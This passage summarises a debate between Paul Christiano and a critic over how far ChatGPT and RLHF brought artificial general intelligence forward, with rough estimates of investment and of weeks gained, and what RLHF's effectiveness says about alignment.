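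The argument about money was partly a misunderstanding. The critic was counting all investment in AI, which they put at $200–500 billion for 2023. They guessed that this total varied by about half from year to year, and that new products explained about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion was then 8–20% of the variation due to products. Christiano had thought the claim was about a much smaller total. He was probably happy to accept a 2–5% increase in investment under the critic's broad definition, although another commenter thought the critic's total was far too high.

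They then tried to convert the money into time:

- Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring artificial general intelligence forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Taking everything into account, he thought that the release of ChatGPT had saved between one and four weeks.
- The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. They thought the new money was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment because more of it would go directly towards general intelligence. They also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies.

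These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. If RLHF caused half of its effect, as the critic believed, RLHF's share is four to eight weeks on the critic's figures and half a week to two weeks on Christiano's. Christiano's view implies a smaller share, because he thought imitation would have done nearly as well. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. All these numbers are guesses, and both Christiano and the critic said they were very uncertain about parts of the calculation.

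The assessment also depends on whether someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano was sure someone would have, and named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as a person who would have developed it or something equally good. The critic answered that Schulman was motivated by safety and might not have worked on RLHF if colleagues had argued that it would speed up commercial use. The critic knew of no other capabilities-focused laboratory that had set up its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which many former OpenAI employees had joined.

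Another commenter argued that the early work on RLHF achieved nothing if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or better still makes a difference, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. But an earlier start also brings the harms forward. If RLHF arrived a year early, companies had an extra year to sell it, just as safety researchers had an extra year to build on it.

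Christiano also doubted that a delay would have been worth much. He argued that if people had avoided RLHF, they would have underestimated AI systems for longer and then caught up more abruptly. Because he expected most useful safety work to come later, he valued time gained in 2022 less than time gained closer to the danger. The critic worried more about lasting changes. They thought that with Microsoft and Google both competing, regulation would become harder and less careful organisations would take the lead. A third commenter thought big companies might welcome regulation if it burdened smaller rivals more.

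The critic's argument that RLHF did a lot of harm depends on RLHF being very effective, whereas Christiano, who helped invent it, argued that people overestimate its effect. If the critic was right about ChatGPT, human judgements did a great deal to make a language model behave as its developer wanted, which would be evidence for bounded outer alignment at the level of a consumer product. If Christiano was right, the harm was small, but ChatGPT's popularity is also weaker evidence that RLHF improved its behaviour.
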